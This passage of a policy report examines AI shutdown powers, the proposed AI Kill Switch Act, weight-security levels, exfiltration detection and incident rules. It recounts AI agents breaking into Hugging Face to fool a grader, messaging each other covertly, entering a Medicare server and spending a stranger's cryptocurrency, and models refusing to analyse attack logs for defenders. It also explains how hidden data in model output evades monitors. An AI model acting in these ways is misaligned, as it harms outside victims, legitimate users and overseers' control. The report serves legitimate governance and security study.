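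where $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the time the agent needs to start running somewhere else. Suppose noticing takes 48 hours, locating the machines 6, a court order 72 and disconnection 1. The agent then has 127 hours, or more than five days. A law that cut the wait for authority to an hour would reduce the total to 56 hours, almost all of it spent noticing. New legal powers would therefore achieve little without better monitoring.

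### Preventing a restart and replacing the service

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and has stopped all activity. The check is needed because a model may report that it has stopped while a script is still running or a scheduled job is set to start it again. The drill should include agents working in teams.

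The operator must also cancel passwords and digital keys, including any the agent created for itself. A complete inventory matters here, but no one has one in the Brown scenario. Physical checks, such as the MIRI draft's inspections of chips that owners have turned off, are more reliable for machines the authorities know about. They can enforce a years-long halt, but they are too slow to catch an agent that moves between rented servers in an afternoon.

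Replacing the service mostly takes preparation. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models. A hospital that had built its appointment system on Fable 5 would still have needed to know beforehand whether that system worked with an older model. Officials will be more reluctant to stop a model when more customers depend on it and have no alternative.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

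Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that buys 40 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the threshold is

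$$4 \times 10^{7} \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is nearly sixty times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

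Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off specific users or all users, and shut the model down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, running it on fewer chips, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

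- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

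The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The news agency Anadolu notes that the government would not get direct access to the company's servers.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the department took up to five days to answer. If the department didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. For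 a company that earned $50 billion a year, that fine would equal about three and a half hours' revenue, and the department might need a court order to force compliance.

The bill would make an order like June's clearer and more accountable, but it would barely cover the Brown scenario. The firm in that scenario is too small to qualify, and the developer that does qualify has no control over the agent. Orders would go to AI companies, not to data centres, network providers or utilities. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

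The July attack might not have counted either. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could avoid the dispute by making the bill cover any test that affects an outsider's computers.

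To become law, the bill would need approval from House committees, both chambers and the president. It lapses if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

### Objections to a kill switch

Critics worry first that the power could be abused. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The June order shows the risk, because it came without details of the security concern and Anthropic disputed the evidence behind it. A government could use the same power against a company that had criticised it.

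However, the June order also shows that the government can already disable a model, with fewer safeguards than the bill, which would require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. Anthropic complained about the order but still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear and fair statutory process. The bill's weak point is slow appeals. A wrongly accused company could be offline for a week before the department had to answer, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The definition of an incident is also loose, since it could cover any system that pursues an unintended goal, whether it endangers a power station or misreads a spreadsheet. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have yet to make clear who would use an off switch, what it would turn off and when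 that would be justified.

A shutdown channel can also be attacked. Criminals or a foreign government could forge an order to take down a competitor or a hospital's software, and IT Brew asks whether agents that can escape their limits could disable the switch. Digital signatures make forgery harder, and an operator can keep the controls on separate equipment that the agent can't reach. The bill leaves the switch with each company, so someone who broke into one government office could not turn off the whole industry, but the security of each switch depends on the company.

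A harder problem is that critical services may rely on a model, and IT Brew notes that stopping it could disrupt them. The bill directs officials to consider that danger. Switching customers to an older model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault and an intruder doesn't control the servers both models share.

Jason Rebholz, head of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. This is a good objection to the idea that one switch could stop all AI, but the bill doesn't claim that. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues more modestly that no law now guarantees that the largest companies can shut down their own systems (Roll Call, *AI companies would need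 ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Another supporter, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that companies with good brakes can release products faster.

But if companies put agents into riskier jobs because they trust the off switch, a switch that fails does more damage. The false confidence would be greatest where a company had tested its switch only on copies of the agent that it ran itself.

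### Last-resort options for the whole world

Once a rogue system has spread to many countries, no company or national regulator can reach every copy. Governments could still try shutting down large parts of the internet to stop copies from spreading and coordinating, an option Michael Vermeer considered for RAND. This would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably would not work completely because the internet has so many alternative routes. Copies already on isolated machines would also keep running.

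Governments might instead release a specialised AI to hunt down the copies. That would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and the specialised AI could itself escape control. Vermeer tentatively concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide.

This strengthens the case for preparing to stop a system while it is still in a few known places. It also gives states a reason to care about their neighbours' preparations. If one country takes five days to act, other countries will also have to deal with the copies that spread in that time.

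### What a treaty would have to add

A treaty would first have to require each party to give its own officials the power to stop a system. If the Brown study is right, the United States could promise rapid shutdown now and still lack the legal means to force an unwilling operator to comply. Inspectors would need to read each party's laws and check that they cover data centres, network companies and private power plants.

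The parties would also need to agree on what triggers a shutdown. They could agree fairly easily on deaths and economic damage after the fact, but a shutdown triggered by these would come late. Behaviour such as sabotaging a stop order or copying weights to an outside server gives earlier warning and leaves records that experts from both sides could examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, which negotiators could adapt so that a low level required notice and a high one required shutdown. An unintended goal is too vague to be a trigger on its own, because one government could see it in any malfunction of a rival's model.

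Joint drills would show whether the powers work in practice. Inspectors could choose the time, send a signed order to stop one model, and time each step until all its copies had stopped and its access rights no longer worked. The drill would have to cover all the operator's declared sites at once, since a drop in power use at one data centre might mean only that the work had moved to another. Even one drill can expose a missing telephone number or a backup generator that nobody had counted, but a few drills would not prove much about reliability. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for tests of models.

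Governments would need to warn one another much sooner than the 15 days the American bill gives companies to report an incident, because a fast-moving agent could be in several countries by then. A first notice within an hour or two could name the model, the suspected sites and the kind of behaviour, and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. A state that planned to withdraw a widely used model should also tell the countries whose hospitals and utilities depend on it. The June order cut off users worldwide on the evening it arrived, and a foreign government that received no explanation could have mistaken a safety measure for economic pressure.

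The hardest rules would cover systems hosted abroad. Suppose an American company's model runs in a data centre in Norway and breaks into banks in Japan. The American bill would let officials order the company to act and investigate overseas as far as applicable law allows, but it would give them no power over the Norwegian operator, and Japan could only ask for help. A treaty could require Norway to keep an office open day and night and carry out a justified request within a few hours.

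States would worry that rivals might use such requests to disable their AI industries. The treaty could limit each request to named machines and a stop of, say, 72 hours. The host could then switch the machines back on unless the requesting state had produced evidence. If the requesting state was wrong, it would pay for the lost computing time. A host might still refuse when its own military used the machines, and an agent could move to a country outside the treaty. In that case, members could only block network traffic from the site. This would require many private companies to act together and would fail if they missed one route.

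## Engineering studies: protecting models from theft and misuse

A company can't shut down a stolen copy of its model, so a shutdown duty depends partly on security. Engineers have to guard against thieves who copy the weights, people with ordinary accounts who ask the model for help with something harmful, and saboteurs who alter the model, its training data or the data centre.

| Threat | What a treaty could require | How an inspector could test it |
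|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security matched to the model's danger, with a physical cap on outgoing data | Hire attackers to smuggle out a dummy file |
| Tampering | Signed code, screened training data, checked chips | Compare the running model with a registered fingerprint, and X-ray a sample of chips |
| Misuse | Release in stages, filters, monitoring of accounts | Attack through ordinary accounts, and count the harmless requests refused |

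### The five security levels

Most discussion of the security of model weights uses a scale from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some measures and tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, internal reviews |
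| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Attacks by an elite outside team that has seen the code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, trial thefts of the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, a search for unknown software flaws |

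The same government can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how much it wants the model. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A treaty that required protection "against state hackers" would therefore be ambiguous unless it specified a security level.

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company can patch all its software and still have its model weights stolen through a forgotten backup or a bribed engineer. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

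RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Negotiators who wrote "SL5" into a treaty would be agreeing on a goal but not on how to reach it.

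### Where leading developers stand

AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. That estimate may be too high. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops. Any company where this still happens fails one of the SL2 measures.

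Insiders are another weak point. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals broke into a cloud provider used by Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. From there they reached Fireworks' development machines and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data.

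*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that new data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent theft, but those reasons may not justify the most expensive defences. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could implement its ASL-3 safeguards alone, but that the protections it once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. A company has an obvious interest in saying that expensive duties should also apply to its competitors. But if Anthropic's claim is true, it is a good argument for common rules, because a company would not fall behind by obeying rules that also bind its competitors.

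### Buildings designed to keep the weights in

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility that engineers could build today with proven technology. The two judgements are compatible because the 2026 design does much less than an ordinary data centre. It only runs finished models, and its software is fixed.

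The design has three main features. Partitioning divides the facility into zones, so an intruder in one zone doesn't automatically reach the weights in another. Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction, so a hacker can't reverse them by changing their software. For example, a cable may have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. Proofs are laborious, so RAND keeps the components few and simple, and applies formal verification to the procedures that move data between zones.

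This requires operators to accept limited connectivity, unchanging software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they won't suit general use. It also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. Any cost estimate will be rough until someone has built a prototype.

Training and research need more freedom than that. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to cover both in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. The network they propose has no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, run only approved and signed code, and use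 hardware to cap outgoing data.

Under this draft, no outside customer could use a protected model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose AI does most of its AI research, so less of the model's value comes from customers. Each enclave must also be in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. These rules might make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. That would burden developers but help inspectors, who would have fewer buildings to watch.

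The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the delay comes from hardware, because commercial AI chips don't yet have all the protections the draft requires, chipmakers' threat models leave out physical attacks, and new security features take years to design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could be built before it is ready.

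### How long would a copy take to leave?

A leading model's weights are an enormous file, much larger than a password or a design document. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a forum post, proposed a defence based on this size. Capping the amount of data that can be sent out of a building would make uploading the weights so slow that a thief would do better to steal them physically, and guards can search people for drives.

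Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and the cap is 5,000 bits a second. A full copy would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{5 \times 10^{3}} = 1.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 51\ \text{years}$$

A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need almost 13 years. But the cap has to apply to the whole building. If each of 10,000 servers could send 5,000 bits a second and each leaked a different piece of the model, the whole model would be out in about 44 hours. The limit would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights elsewhere, giving people more time to shut it down.

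An output limit of 5,000 bits a second allows only about 150 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each. That is enough to report research results but far too little for a public chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits in 2024. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Both views have merit, because the effect of a limit depends heavily on whether the model serves the public.

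A popular language model service has to send out a great deal of text, and an intruder who controls the server can hide stolen data in it. The model usually has several plausible next tokens at each step, and the intruder can choose among them according to a code. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the calculation with the same random seed and compare the tokens. In their example, the service for a one-terabyte model sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, enough for an intruder to extract the weights in about a day. The check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, so extraction would take more than 200 days.

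False alarms make this harder in practice because honest servers don't always produce identical tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the earlier rule as a simple alarm on four small models, and it went off for nearly every honest stream of 250 responses. The paper's own method adds up weak evidence across many responses. It raised no false alarms in the tests, and it detected an intruder who didn't know the random seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. An intruder who did know the seed sometimes escaped. On one model, the method did not detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses.

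At that rate, a service sending out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take nearly three years to leak a terabyte, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But it would leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. Monitoring text therefore protects weights reasonably well but is poor protection for small secrets, including the keys that might decrypt the weights.

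### Testing protection against theft

Without putting the real weights at risk, an inspector could place a dummy file of the same size on a company's protected servers and hire attackers to try to get it out. The inspector would also try to exceed the cap on outgoing data and trace every cable that leaves the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes the related point that network taps, which intercept a data centre's traffic, work only if they capture all or almost all of it.

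Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their strictest proposal for AI combines audits, site inspections, incident reports, whistleblower protection and trial break-ins by government hackers. A company that fell short would first have to file a plan to correct the problem, and could later face growing penalties or have its operations suspended. They concede that this option would burden industry most, and that excessive rules could shut out small firms. Their voluntary options are cheaper but would probably leave security uneven, and a treaty built on them would give other countries little reassurance.

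A test break-in that succeeds proves that the defences are inadequate, but one that fails shows only that those attackers couldn't get in. This matters little at SL3, because an agency can hire people as skilled as a criminal gang. It can't hire a top intelligence service, and no service would reveal its best methods to test a foreign company. At SL4 and SL5, inspectors would have to rely much more on the design: whether the network is truly isolated, who can open the enclave, and whether any one person can do so alone. These details would be useful to a thief, so the inspections carry the usual risk of exposing secrets.

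Even if a leading model's weights were perfectly protected, rivals could still catch up by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, senior American officials called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers. Research methods also leak, and a later RAND report finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. A treaty could define distillation through fraudulent accounts as a violation, but it could hardly prevent engineers from taking what they know to a new job.

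### Tampering with a model or its data centre

A saboteur might plant false examples in training data, swap a chip for an altered one or change the weights after training. The model could then behave well until a particular phrase appears, then follow someone else's instructions. RAND's five levels deal only with theft, so a treaty would need separate rules on tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues would let only signed, authorised code run on chips that handle the weights. To check the model, an inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the running weights and compare it with one the developer had registered. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. The inspector wouldn't need to take a copy away or understand how the model works.

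A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the model since registration, but not that its training data were clean. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold outside data in an isolated area until automated tools and people have examined them, but they say the best available defences fall short against sophisticated attackers. A treaty could fairly require developers to quarantine and examine the data, but it would be dishonest to require a guarantee that the data are clean.

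For hardware, the draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of 100,000 chips were altered, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the chance would fall to about 3% if a saboteur had altered only ten. Inspectors would do better to check every chip in the few places where a single bad one could do serious damage, such as the machines that store encryption keys.

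National standards for this work are only beginning. NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July. The draft analyses threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. Treaty negotiators could borrow from it, though other states might distrust a standard that one party could rewrite.

### Misuse and staged release

The defences described so far don't stop a customer who logs in normally and asks for help with a crime. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and some add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. They can also limit who can use the model.

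In 2026 developers limited access to models that were unusually good at hacking. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI soon did much the same with a cybersecurity model before releasing it more widely, and Google gave one to a few testers in July, according to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing, its programme, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The general release came in June with Fable 5. Anthropic had modified it to be less effective at hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*.

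Staged release gives defenders a head start, which lasts until somebody else offers a similar model without the same restrictions. The risk of unauthorised access also rises as more organisations are included. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 78%. However, the developer can cancel a stolen account, which it can't do with stolen weights.

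Evidence from the June dispute is mixed. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but government testers still judged the safeguards extremely strong, according to Anthropic. Both findings can be right, because a filter may stop nearly every attempt and still fail against a determined expert. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The company therefore has to detect repeated attempts and close the account, as well as filter each request.

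Safeguards can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to help analyse the attack. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to process the logs, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. The refusals may have delayed its response to the attack. A treaty that rewarded companies only for blocking harmful requests would lead to more such cases.

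An inspector should measure both how easily people can get dangerous help from a model and how often it refuses legitimate requests. Skilled testers could use ordinary accounts for a fixed number of hours, on tasks the company hasn't seen, and record how much work it took to get dangerous help. Others would submit genuine requests from doctors, biologists and security staff and count the refusals. Sample sizes that are adequate for shutdown tests would be less informative here, because someone trying to misuse a model looks for the one request in a thousand that succeeds and then shares it. The agency would have to repeat the test as methods of misuse improved, and keep successful methods secret until the company had fixed the fault.

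Treaty rules would also have to cover model versions that customers never see. OpenAI had set up the models in the July incident to refuse fewer hacking commands because it was testing their abilities. Developers need such versions to find out what a model can do, and should keep them under tighter security than the public version.

### Published and stolen weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the developer's control. Each copy is complete, and its holder can make more, remove the safeguards by further training, and run the model without telling anyone. Running a model costs very little compared with building it. In 2024, RAND put the reported training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

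A developer can't promise to shut down copies of its model that it no longer controls. A state could at most order cloud companies to look for the model and stop it. They could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but any alteration would defeat that check. Limits on large groups of chips would still help, because a thief would need such a group to run thousands of copies. No one could shut down a few copies running on privately owned machines.

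The same is true when the developer releases the weights on purpose. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines open models as those whose weights anyone can download, run, adapt and inspect. Many people value these freedoms. Researchers can study an open model without the developer's permission, and a hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers. A foreign government needn't fear that the US government will switch off its AI, as it did with Fable 5. A company under attack can rely on an open model even if every commercial service refuses to help.

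Transformer sets out the opposing case that Chinese companies' habit of releasing weights could spread dangerous abilities to terrorists and criminals. This objection applies only to models with dangerous abilities. An open translation model poses little risk, and forbidding it would give more power to a few large companies without improving safety.

A treaty could allow developers to publish model weights by default but require the most capable models to pass a test first. The test would have to be stricter than for a closed model, because the developer can't correct a mistake after publication, and testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. If the model failed, the developer could still offer it as a service and apply again once defences had improved. For open models, a duty to decide carefully before publishing would in effect replace the duty to shut down. Supporters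 of open models could reasonably ask for a deadline and a right of appeal, so that a delay doesn't become a permanent ban.

### Would states protect what they want to steal?

Governments often hack one another. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Intelligence services would probably target AI models too, because the models are so valuable.

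A duty to protect one's own models is fairly easy to accept, since a state that neglects it mostly harms itself, and the duty does not require a state to stop spying. A state that is behind in AI has more reason to hesitate, because better security everywhere would close off theft, one of its cheapest ways to catch up. It might still agree in return for something else, such as access to chips.

A promise not to steal would be much weaker. Victims often don't notice a theft, and a state that discovered one might stay silent to protect its sources. Such a promise would also conflict with verification under the MIRI draft, which relies on each country's intelligence services to catch cheating. The draft also permits cyber sabotage of a forbidden project, which would be much harder against a data centre built to SL5.

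States would probably resist inspection more than the duty itself, because an inspector who finds a hole in a company's defences could tell their own government. The agency could reduce this danger by letting the host country's testers carry out the trial break-ins while foreign observers chose the targets and recorded only whether the testers extracted the dummy file. The observers would then have to trust that the testers really tried. Another difficulty arises where a government enters its own companies' systems at will. RAND warns that companies in such countries will find it much harder to secure their weights, and a certificate showing that they can keep out foreign hackers would not show that they can keep out the domestic security service.

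The parties could begin by requiring SL3 for every model above an agreed level of danger. Criminals and disgruntled employees threaten all the parties, inspectors can test the defences by attacking them, and no intelligence service would have to give up much. The parties could also require each state to protect any dangerous weights it holds, however it obtained them. A government that had stolen a model could comply without admitting the theft, though inspectors couldn't check weights it denied having.

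## Incident records: writing limits on unintended harm

A treaty can forbid theft or misuse by naming the act. Unintended harm is harder to forbid because nobody chooses it. Negotiators could instead limit the damage itself, the abilities of the models people may run, the use of models without evidence of safety, or the time a developer takes to report and fix a problem.

### Four ways to write the rule

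| Kind of rule | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Cap on outcomes | No AI system operated from a party's territory shall unintentionally cause 10 deaths or $100 million of damage in another state. |
| Cap on capabilities | No developer shall run a model that can break out of the agency's standard test network, except in a building with no outside connection. |
| Safety argument | Before releasing a model, or running it with its safeguards off, a developer shall satisfy an independent reviewer, with written evidence, that it will not cause serious harm. |
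| Report and correct | A developer that learns its system has entered someone else's computers without permission shall report this within 24 hours, and shall not resume the work until it has fixed the cause. |

The figures in the first rule match those in the American AI Kill Switch Act, which would use them to trigger emergency orders. Inspectors could enforce an outcome cap without knowing how a model works. But the cap takes effect only after people have died, and a clean record is weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. A system with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and it would comply with the cap throughout.

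A capability cap works earlier, because testers can measure an ability before anyone is harmed by it. Companies already sort models by ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But a more capable model may be less inclined to cause harm, so a cap on ability alone can treat the better-behaved model as the greater danger. In a simulated hacking exercise run by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, did so in 33%.

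Requiring a safety argument puts the burden of proof on the developer. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, set a partial precedent when it reviewed sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A treaty would also have to specify what happens when the reviewer is not convinced. The reporting rule assumes that some failures will happen and is meant to prevent repeats, but it depends on somebody noticing the first failure.

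### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write a working attack on a known software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed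 came from the hardest 22%.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. On 20 July the two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly a day later. OpenAI disclosed it quickly once it knew, but it learned of the break-in a week after the attack ended, and Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced it.

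There had been warnings for two months. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, and some had used strangers' leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator powers over it. The company made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

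### Claude models on the real internet

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a fuller account in September, it reported a fourth incident. An outside firm had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

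In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records there. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task but could not, and it broke into other people's systems.

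Anthropic found all four incidents by searching its own records. The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting material for METR. The public learned of it about eight months after it happened.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A first report can be wrong about the cause even when the company is trying to be open, so a duty to report incidents has to include a duty to correct earlier reports.

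### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on medical spending for an internal test. An Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, then read internal files and wrote a small test file. It did not access patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

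TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's warning to the government. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, until it reviewed old runs on 11 August. It emailed the government 30 days later and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was slow too. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

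The breach is one of many such incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) notes that most dated from May or June but came to light months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

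### Which rule would have worked?

| Rule | Hugging Face | Claude incidents | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome cap | No | No | No |
| Capability cap | Yes, if it applied during testing | Probably for Mythos 5, less clearly for Opus 4.6 | Unclear; the website was an old system |
| Safety argument | Only if it covered internal tests | Only if it covered internal tests | Only if it covered internal tests |
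| Report and correct | Yes, from the first signs in May | Only once Anthropic had searched its records | It would have shortened the delay but not prevented the breach |

The outcome cap fails in every column because nobody died and no known loss came near $100 million. Negotiators could fix this by counting break-ins instead of dollars. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first enforce their existing laws against computer intrusion. But those laws usually depend on a person's intent, and no person intended these break-ins. A treaty could hold the operator responsible for any unauthorised entry, whatever the intent. That would cover all three columns, but only after the entry had taken place.

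Requiring developers to make a safety argument only before release would have missed nearly all of these incidents. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Medicare agent was also internal. If the requirement had covered tests with the safeguards off, a reviewer could have asked Anthropic's partner to show that its test machines had no internet connection. Trying to load a web page on them would have shown that they were connected.

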